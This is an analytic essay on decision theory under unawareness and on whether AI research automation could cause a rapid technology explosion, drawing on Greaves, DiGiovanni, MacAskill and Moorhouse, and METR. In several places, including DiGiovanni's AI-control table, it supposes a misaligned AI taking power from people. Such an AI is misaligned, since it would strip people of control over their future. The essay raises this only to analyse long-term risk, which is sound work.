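To compare plans, an analyst lists the outcomes each plan might have, gives each outcome a probability p and a value v, and adds up the products: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … . The list has to be complete, so that the probabilities sum to 1, and each entry has to be specific enough to have a definite value. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain can meet both conditions, because "rain" and "no rain" cover everything. Unawareness is the inability to write such a list. An official assessing Midgley's refrigerants in 1930 might have been unsure how often they would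 leak, but would not have listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of an outcome worth 10 more than doing nothing, and a 5% chance of some outcome nobody has listed. If v is how much better or worse the unlisted outcomes are, on average, than doing nothing, the plan's expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05v, or 9.5 + 0.05v. The plan is worth adopting as long as v is above −190. Unlisted outcomes about as important as the listed one would hardly affect the decision. But if they could be thousands of times more important, and nobody can say whether they would be better or worse than doing nothing, the 9.5 is almost no help in deciding whether to adopt the plan.

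### Revising the list after a surprise

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when people become aware of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, people start with a fixed list of possibilities and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. Karni and Vierø called their rule "reverse Bayesianism" because it covers lists that grow. Under the rule, people reduce the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratio between any two old ones stays the same: P′(A)/P′(B) = P(A)/P(B).

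For example, a doctor in 1895 might have thought a burn on a patient's hand was 60% likely to be from heat and 40% likely to be from chemicals. The next year, doctors began to notice that X-rays could burn skin. If the doctor then gave X-rays a 10% probability, heat would fall to 54% and chemicals to 36%, but the ratio between them would still be three to two.

The rule can go wrong when the new idea is relevant to the old comparison. A physicist convinced by Kelvin in 1862 might have given odds of nine to one that the Sun was less than 500 million years old. Suppose a colleague had then suggested nuclear fusion as a possible source of its heat, with no evidence for it. Under the rule, the physicist would keep the odds at nine to one. But the case for a young Sun depended on there being no such source, so even the suggestion of one weakens that case.

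Reverse Bayesianism also leaves open how much probability a new possibility should get, and it applies only once somebody has described that possibility. In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended the theory to let people reserve some probability for consequences they cannot yet describe. The extension represents how a person feels about the unknown, as shown by their choices. But anyone planning for a hard takeoff also needs to know how much probability to reserve and whether to expect the surprise to be good or bad, and the extension does not settle either question.

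### Simple and complex cluelessness

Perhaps the good and bad surprises cancel out. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that this is a reasonable assumption in some cases but not others.

If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly change when you both arrive everywhere else that day, and so delay other people. Some of them are going to conceive a child, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to produce a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends partly on your decision to stop.

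These effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their sum will on average be about 80 away from zero. That distance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. So you cannot know that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

You can still expect helping her to be better than walking on. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking on would. If you assign the same probability to each such possibility and its counterpart, the remote effects cancel out, and the difference in expected value is just the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

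The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you could give red a probability of a half, because the book is either red or not, or a tenth, because red is one of ten colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks a restricted version clearly holds in cases like the old lady's, where every story has an exact counterpart.

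Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. Some also worry that when foreigners pay for health care, citizens put less pressure on their own governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply. Greaves notes that no plausible principle requires assigning a probability of 50% whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

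Unforeseen technology can involve either kind. A scientist's choice of lunch might lead by chance to a terrible invention, but so might any other lunch. By contrast, there are specific reasons to expect that publishing the scientist's research would help both people looking for defences and people looking for weapons.

### DiGiovanni's argument

Bostrom remarked that nobody would have a reason to try to influence a completely unpredictable future. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, reaches a similar conclusion from conflicting information instead of total ignorance. His argument has five premises and concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone affected, however distant they are in space or time.

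1. To prefer plan A to plan B on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect A's total consequences to be better. It is not enough that A seems like a good thing to do.
2. People are unaware of many of those consequences, and can describe most of the others only coarsely. "A misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a future in which it leaves people 1% of the reachable universe and one in which it turns everything into paperclips.
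3. Any single figure for a plan's total value is therefore arbitrary. A more honest estimate is an imprecise expected value, which is a set of figures, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details.
4. One plan is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every one of those ways.
5. For any two real plans, some reasonable ways favour one plan and some favour the other.

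It follows that nobody is justified in ranking any plan above any other from the impartial standpoint. Doing nothing is also a plan, so the argument gives it no advantage.

DiGiovanni gives two main grounds for the fifth premise. The first is that the considerations people have thought of are a biased sample. People who want to act tend to think of reasons for acting, and ideas spread partly because they are interesting. Suppose you support a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then learn that the campaign might help a misaligned AI gain public sympathy and take over. You should perhaps become more pessimistic about the considerations you have not yet discovered, but it is hard to say by how much.

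The other is that breaking the future into finer categories doesn't help enough. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future give 1,024 categories. Each needs a probability and a value, and each has its own catch-all.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem using the example of work on AI control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI can do. He considers four ways the long-term future could go and estimates how the work would change the probability of each. The two columns of values below differ only in the value assigned to a future run by benevolent people.

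| Who settles space | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that has taken power from people | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In other versions, the values stay fixed and the work itself backfires, for instance by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni admits that he made up the numbers, and says this is his point, because nobody has a good reason to prefer more precise ones.

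The table shows how the sign could change, but not that both columns are reasonable. In the second column, a future run by benevolent people is worth less than a third as much as one run by an AI that has disempowered them. Someone who rejects that estimate will want an argument for including it. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who believe that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the long-term future. Most of the dispute is about how wide a range of estimates is reasonable.

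#### Two plans that cannot be ranked

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the comparison works. A government has done research on defending against unfamiliar technologies and must decide whether to publish it or keep it secret. If the coming inventions favour defenders, publishing is worth 100 and secrecy 50. If they favour attackers, publishing is worth 0 and secrecy 30. Let q be the probability that they favour defenders. The expected value of publishing is 100q and that of secrecy is 30 + 20q, so publishing is better if q is above 0.375. Suppose the evidence only narrows q to between 0.2 and 0.7.

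| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 20 | 70 |
| Keep secret | 34 | 44 |

Neither plan is better at both ends, so under DiGiovanni's fourth premise they cannot be ranked. This differs from a tie, in which making secrecy worth 1 more would make it the better plan. Here the plans would remain unranked, because publishing would still win by 70 to 45 when q is 0.7. Plans with overlapping ranges can sometimes be ranked, however. If the government found a way to publish that cost 5 less, the value of publishing would run from 25 to 75 instead of 20 to 70. Those ranges overlap, but the cheaper way is better whatever q is.

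Even a government that is sure q is 0.5 could find its ranking reversed. Suppose it values publishing at 50 and secrecy at 40. An adviser then points out that attackers could use the published designs to rehearse, with a 10% chance of a loss of 150. This lowers the value of publishing to 35, so secrecy is better. Another adviser then realises that outsiders would find and fix flaws, which is worth 8, so publishing is ahead again at 43. After several such reversals, the government should expect more. DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruists are in this position. For example, early warnings about dangerous AI may have encouraged some people to found companies that build it.

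The government still has to choose, and Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that no other option beats under every estimate, so the government may choose either. A restrictive rule permits only an option that no other option beats under any estimate, so the government may choose neither. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best captures why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but is unsure how important the problem is.

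### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026) lists the selected entries. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition received 76 essays, and the judges saw promise in the winners but did not significantly change their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument withstood the essays' criticisms, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had contributed some of the argument's key points.

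Michael Dickens, who made the shortlist, defends acting on your best guess. He points out that unawareness affects every decision. For example, the sandwich you are about to eat could contain a danger you have never heard of. Geopolitical forecasters don't have a complete list of what might happen either, yet their probabilities are better than chance. Dickens places predictions about dice, elections and the far future on a continuous range, and sees no point on it where people should stop making estimates.

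DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. But people understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many, whereas nobody has ever checked a forecast of the total value of the future. Dickens is right that there is no sharp boundary, but forecasts can become useless gradually. A weather forecaster asked about a day next month can use the seasonal average, but nobody has a record of past takeoffs to average.

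DiGiovanni and Dickens also disagree about what it means to have no idea. DiGiovanni imagines someone who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The number of signatures on an open letter supporting a pause then rises from 34,000 to 40,000. If having no idea meant a probability of exactly 50%, even this weak evidence should make the person favour a pause. DiGiovanni thinks it should not, while Dickens thinks the person has learned something and may update on it. Both could be right, because if the signatures moved the government's range for q from 0.2–0.7 to 0.21–0.71, the government would have learned something but still could not rank its plans.

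A more practical defence is that people lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong. If it is right, no plan is better than any other, so they might as well follow their best guess. DiGiovanni replies that people have other reasons, such as honesty and care for their families, which still apply when impartial reasons give no guidance. Following the best guess is therefore safe when it agrees with those other reasons, as it might for someone whose work on AI safety also protects their children, but not when it involves breaking a promise for the sake of the far future.

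In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West instead argues that someone surprised by a new argument often already had the relevant facts and lacked only the computation that combines them. On this view, people's estimates are the interim results of reasoning with limited computing power. A chess player short of time is in a similar position and can sensibly act on the best analysis so far. This account fits powers that follow from known physics by a very long calculation, but not those that depend on undiscovered facts, as nuclear fission did in 1890.

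### From near-term effects to total value

Total value (T) is the sum of near-term value (N) and later value (D). Marc Moffett, another shortlisted entrant, argues that ignorance of D does not by itself make N useless as a guide to T. If one plan is better in the near term, it is also better overall unless later effects reverse the order. Moffett thinks some kinds of action make a reversal unlikely. Education, for instance, helps people learn more, notice their mistakes and correct them. Later effects also depend on what people do, and even selfish people want to avoid the worst outcomes.

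This works only if it narrows the range for D enough. Suppose education is ahead by 10 in the near term, and its later effects could be anywhere from 100 worse than the alternative's to 120 better. The total then ranges from −90 to 130, so the near-term lead doesn't show which option is better. Moffett needs a reason to think that the later effects are no worse than −10.

Jim Buhler, who also entered the competition, doubted that there is one. Education may help people who want to speed up AI as much as those who want to make it safe. DiGiovanni answers arguments from history in a similar way. A philanthropist in 1800 would have done well to promote peace and reflection, but mainly because of how human societies worked over the next two centuries. Other mechanisms may determine what happens across the cosmos. Moffett's point about self-interest is stronger for ordinary progress than for a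 hard takeoff, in which people might have no time to notice a harmful effect and correct it.

### Simple and robust arguments

Toby Crisford suggests giving little weight to speculative arguments about enormous effects. He starts by assuming that two randomly chosen actions usually differ little in value, by about as much as the range of good and bad that one person might experience. In his view, only strong evidence should move anyone far from that assumption.

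A standard formula shows the effect. If the prior expectation is zero with standard deviation s, and an estimate x has an error with standard deviation e, then, assuming bell curves, the revised estimate is x × s²/(s² + e²). If s is 10, a careful trial that finds a benefit of 20, with e = 5, gives a revised estimate of 16. A speculative argument for a harm of 10,000, with e = 10,000, gives a revised estimate of about −0.01, which the trial's result easily outweighs.

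The answer depends on the choice of s. If s is 1,000, the trial's benefit stays at about 20 but the speculative harm becomes about −99, so the total is negative. Crisford defends a small s on the pragmatic grounds that it lets people make decisions, and thinks there may be no objectively correct choice. A small s is a more natural assumption for one person's donation than for a government's AI policy, which could plausibly affect millions of people.

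DiGiovanni accepts that each step in an argument is another chance to be wrong, so any particular long chain of effects is unlikely. But there are many possible chains, and together they could matter more than the simple effects. He sees no reason to assume that these chains cancel out.

### Starting from reasons instead of totals

James Aitchison's entry rejects the first premise. He thinks moral reasoning should begin with the reasons for and against an action, and that a verdict about total welfare is at most a possible conclusion. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the chance of saving a child is a strong reason in favour. The child may also grow up to eat many animals that have suffered, which is a potentially large reason against giving, but nobody knows how to weigh it. Aitchison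 argues that the reason to save the child remains even if the overall balance is unclear.

DiGiovanni does not deny that such reasons exist, but he claims that on balance they favour neither option. Aitchison allows that the weighing may remain indeterminate, so the two agree more than it first appears. Aitchison's approach can guide the donor only if it is combined with a further rule for what to do when some of the reasons cannot be weighed.

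Under one such rule, bracketing, people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. An entrant writing as Impartial Partially, who shared second place, defended a version that considers each affected person separately. Aldred and Tremlett write that, under this version, one action is preferable to another if, as far as the chooser can tell, it is better for someone and not worse for anyone.

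It is hard to decide which effects to group together. Buhler points out that a donor could set aside all effects on animals and conclude that saving the child is good, or could just as well consider only the animals that this child will eat and conclude that it is bad. Treating each person separately removes some of this freedom. DiGiovanni, as a judge, praised the essay but doubted that the approach would give much guidance, because a donation is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

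### Changing how ranges are compared

Elliott Thornley's winning essay shows that a few options can still be ranked even if the ranges are wide. Suppose a government can spend its whole budget on vaccines, spend it all on computer security, or fund a weak compromise, and there are two reasonable estimates of what is coming. Vaccines are worth 100 on the first estimate and 0 on the second, security is worth 0 on the first and 100 on the second, and the compromise is worth 40 on both. Neither vaccines nor security beats the compromise on both estimates. But tossing a coin to choose between vaccines and security has an expected value of 50 on both, so the coin toss beats the compromise even under DiGiovanni's own rule.

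If people can identify cases like this, some plans are better than others. But the method only removes some bad options and doesn't rank the rest. Clifton, commenting in Aldred and Tremlett, gives the example of someone who could keep working at a relatively responsible AI company, which might be the best choice on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the yes-or-no rule with degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the publishing example, the midpoints are 45 and 39 and the half-widths are 25 and 5, so publishing is preferable to degree 6/30, or 0.2. With this measure, a single extreme estimate can't rule out a preference, as it can under DiGiovanni's rule.

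However, the measure is sensitive to where the ranges end. If the lowest reasonable value of q is 0.05 instead of 0.2, both midpoints are 37.5 and the preference disappears. If it is 0, secrecy comes out slightly ahead. Clifton raised this problem in general terms, saying that the boundaries of people's estimates are too fuzzy for the measure to give a clear answer. The measure may still help when one plan is so far ahead that modest changes to the boundaries make no difference.

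### What remains for governments and individuals

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to people who count every consequence for everyone. Most governments and individuals have narrower responsibilities, which can limit how much the unlisted outcomes matter. For the earlier plan worth 9.5 + 0.05v, a health ministry concerned with its country's residents over the next thirty years might have good grounds to put v between −100 and 100. The plan is then worth between 4.5 and 14.5, and the ministry should adopt it. Someone who counts all future life cannot rule out a v of −1,000,000, which would make the plan worth about −50,000.

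Narrowing what people are responsible for does not always solve the problem. Greaves observes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes to pay for schools, changing jobs or having children can involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people live with this and use their judgement. Greaves suggests that the altruist's excessive worry either is also a mistake or comes from something other than this difficulty.

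A hard takeoff makes the problem worse for governments, because events that nobody can describe could affect their own residents within a few years. How much worse depends on the policy. Hospital isolation rooms work in well-understood ways, and their main risk is wasted money. Racing to build a superintelligence before a rival does could save a country's residents or kill them, so a government may be unable to compare that policy with the alternatives even if it considers only its own residents.

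An individual can also have reasons that don't depend on totals, such as a promise or a duty to protect their children. But these reasons don't settle every question about consequences. Toby Tremlett's *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) reports a judge's point that, on any plausible moral view, you should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the children's lives count and the remote effects of saving them do not. A government can partly explain this, because its laws and electorate define whom it is responsible for.

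Anyone who argues for acting early by appealing to the value of all future generations therefore has to answer DiGiovanni's objection, but someone who appeals to the safety of people alive today only has to show that a particular measure is likely to help them and that its possible side effects on them are not too large.

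## Whether AI would compress a century of invention into a few years

The faster research goes, the more unfamiliar inventions people alive today will have to deal with. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years. At that pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would shrink to about eight months. They call a large, sustained rise in the rate of invention a technology explosion. An intelligence explosion would make a technology explosion more likely but would not guarantee one, because machines could keep getting smarter while laboratories, factories and hospitals worked at close to their old speed.

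### How research effort becomes technology

The argument rests on a standard equation from the economics of growth, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is total research effort and c is a constant. Economists usually measure A by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

The equation contains two kinds of diminishing returns. The parameter λ reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", because people who do research at the same time often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up invention only about 32-fold. The parameter β reflects "fishing out", because people tend to find the easy ideas first. They set β at 2.4, so doubling the level of technology cuts the same researchers' pace of invention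 by a factor of about five. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers had grown about 20-fold since 1930 while productivity grew no faster than before.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technology eventually grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that multiplies the level of technology, A, by about 3.5. To achieve the same increase in a decade, research effort has to rise in two ways.

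- To invent ten times as fast, R must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
- To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, R must then grow at ten times its usual rate, or 40% a year. Over the decade that multiplies it by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29.

Multiplying the two gives about 620, hence their figure of "600 or more". That figure is somewhat low. Growth of 4% a year for a century multiplies effort by 50, not 29, and ideas would be just as hard to find in the fast decade, so the total should be about 1,100. If effort grew smoothly instead of jumping at the start, most of the inventing would come late and the total would be about 2,700. These corrections hardly affect the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to raise research effort by far more than that.

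The result is much more sensitive to λ. The table uses their method and keeps the usual growth in researchers at 4%.

| λ | Jump needed to invent ten times as fast | Total increase over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 290 |
| 0.75 | 21.5 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 290,000 |

Changing β makes no difference if "a century of progress" means what human researchers would have achieved in the next hundred years, because a higher β slows them and the AI researchers equally. β does matter if the goal is a fixed amount of technology, such as the 3.5-fold rise, because effort must then grow by 12.5% × β/λ a year after the jump. With λ at 0.75, halving β to 1.2 lowers the total to about 130, and doubling it to 4.8 raises the total to about 7,700.

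A bigger worry is that the equation may have the wrong form. Bloom's data cover a 20-fold rise in effort, which can't show what a ten-million-fold rise would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a variant, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the pace of invention grows with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold rise would then speed up invention only about 13-fold, even before ideas start getting harder to find. They concede that under this variant, the case for a century of invention in a decade is no longer clear.

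### How fast AI could add to research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people it would take to do the same work. They then imagine the ten years after AI effort matches that of all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not keep accelerating its own development. In their aggressive scenario, AI matches human effort early, while training runs can still grow much larger, and it does accelerate its own development.

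| Average growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **AI research effort** | **5-fold** | **25-fold** |
| Increase over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply, because both let people run more AI researchers, or smarter ones. If AI research effort grows fivefold a year, the idea production function gives a century's worth of technology in about five and a half years, and roughly three centuries' worth in ten. With 25-fold growth, the first century's worth takes about three years.

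The growth rates behind these scenarios date from March 2025, when computing power for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2, which works out to a slightly lower rate for algorithms, about 2.5-fold a year.

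If computing power for running AI is still growing 2.5-fold a year, the two rates multiply to about sixfold a year, not counting gains from larger training runs. That is slightly faster than the conservative scenario, which supplies thousands of times more research effort than the equation requires for a century of progress in a decade. The supply of machine thinking is probably sufficient, but it is less certain that machine thinking will fully replace human researchers, or that thinking is what limits invention.

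### The software feedback loop

Part of the difference between the scenarios comes from the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, which then improves it further without more hardware. This loop can easily slow to a stop. The first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, with smaller gains after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers work a little faster on later photocopiers but did not lead to explosive progress in photocopier technology.

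Progress will accelerate only if each further doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. Past data on several kinds of software suggest that doubling the effort usually does this. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there is a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop.

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, state the condition more exactly. Let s be the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when software gets 1% better but the AI doing the research stays the same. Let f be the further change that comes from that AI becoming more capable. Progress accelerates by itself only if s + f is greater than 1. In a made-up example where s and f are both 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and growth slows down. If f rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

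Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This estimate is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising. In a summary for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors called the estimate very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

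A company can greatly speed up its research without starting a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. More productive researchers can speed up progress without changing this number.

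### Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson raised a related objection long before such data existed. He pointed to a weakness in Good's argument, which is that design problems may get harder faster than designers get smarter. Designers also tend to make the most promising improvements first, which leaves harder ones for their successors.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human level. He thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could leave the rest of the world behind this way. He reasoned that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, so a modest change in design can evidently make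 an enormous difference.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor of 1942. The reaction died away while each neutron led to less than one new neutron on average, but doubled every two minutes once the average reached 1.0006. A small improvement in an AI's skill at AI research might similarly be enough to make its self-improvement self-sustaining.

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the computer mouse but never pulled ahead of everyone else. Most of the improvements any team needs come from other people, and Hanson expected the same of AI. He thought an AI's power would depend mainly on a large stock of knowledge that many firms would build and trade, so no single project would get far ahead.

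The world economy began doubling much faster after the arrival of farming, and again after the arrival of industry. Hanson thought another such change, probably from software copies of human brains, could shorten the doubling time to months or even weeks. A century of economic growth at recent rates is about five doublings, which would take five months at one doubling a month. That is faster than anything in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether one project would capture the gains.

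Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself. After three days, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson replied that success in one board game is weak evidence about systems that need broad knowledge.

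Large language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple design works for a very wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But it needed an enormous amount of human writing to learn from, and several companies have remained close in capability, which fits Hanson's view better. None of this shows whether there is a threshold.

### Experiments and equipment

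Research needs physical work and equipment as well as thought. A chemist has to mix chemicals, and a physicist may need a particle accelerator that takes ten years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort (R) into thinking (C) and physical work and equipment (P), with R = C^0.7 × P^0.3. If P stays fixed, thinking has to jump about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold to make invention ten times faster, and then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. Over the decade, thinking has to grow about 7,400-fold in total. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

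That formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. If each instead needs the other, one possible formula is R = 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P), where C is thinking, P is equipment, and both equal 1 today. Unlimited thinking with today's equipment then raises R only to 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Invention speeds up by a factor of 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5, so a century's worth of progress still takes at least forty years.

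With this second formula, raising R by a factor of 620 requires at least 190 times as much physical work and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually provide it in what they call an industrial explosion. In one of their examples, automated factories build more factories, doubling their number every two and a half years, so a 190-fold increase would take about 19 years. In another, each robot earns enough in six months to pay for a second one, and the same increase takes less than four years. Achieving a century of invention in a decade could therefore depend as much on robots as on superintelligence.

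Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out for AI research, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One of their models implied that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely, but a second model that accounted for the growing size of important experiments implied that they cannot.

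MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that physical limits would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. With so much thinking available, AI could plan every experiment very carefully, learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Average progress could also be fast even if some fields did not advance. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development.

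The point about averages applies to the total number of inventions, but not to every individual invention. A fusion power station needs magnets, materials, fuel handling and a licence, so whichever takes longest determines when it can open. Better plasma theory alone would not bring that date much closer.

Delays also differ from limits on quantity. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and six to test it on people. If AI makes the search instant, each drug still takes six years to test, so the process is only 1.7 times faster. But with enough volunteers and money, doctors could test a hundred drugs at once instead of one. Little would seem to change for six years, and then a hundred drugs would arrive together. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such delays could postpone a technology explosion by several years, but they don't think delays would prevent it.

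### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that invention is only the first step. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity made factories much more productive only after their owners rebuilt them around electric motors, which took about forty years. In fields such as medicine, safety rules and the cost of mistakes slow adoption further.

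They apply the same reasoning to AI's own progress. Many skills can only be learned through practice in the real world, and that practice has to be slow when errors are dangerous. Companies testing driverless cars, for example, expand their tests street by street and city by city.

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that scientists already publish far more papers than they used to without making faster progress. If science is short of attention and understanding, more papers from AI could make the shortage worse. In November 2025, they wrote a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do almost all human cognitive work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

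Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for a new medicine or a new kind of factory. It protects them much less against weapons, because a single government can build and use one without waiting for others to adopt it. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its start to Hiroshima. AI companies can also adopt their own tools immediately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote only a few percent of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

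### Evidence from inside Anthropic

More code does not necessarily mean faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it, which Anthropic suspected was also too high. The company also reported that Claude was much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-defined experiment.

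If engineers spent half their time on work that AI could not help with, eight times faster coding would raise their output by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, and instant coding would only double it. Commenters on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out this limit. But if every line of code had needed a fixed amount of other work, the amount of code could not have risen eightfold either. Engineers must have moved to projects that need more code, or written less valuable code.

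METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

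METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, in which case AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like that can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

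AI may also be using up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, whose contribution depends on how much of the fruit they can reach. If agents can make only the easy improvements, progress will be fast until those run out. It will continue only if better agents can make harder ones.

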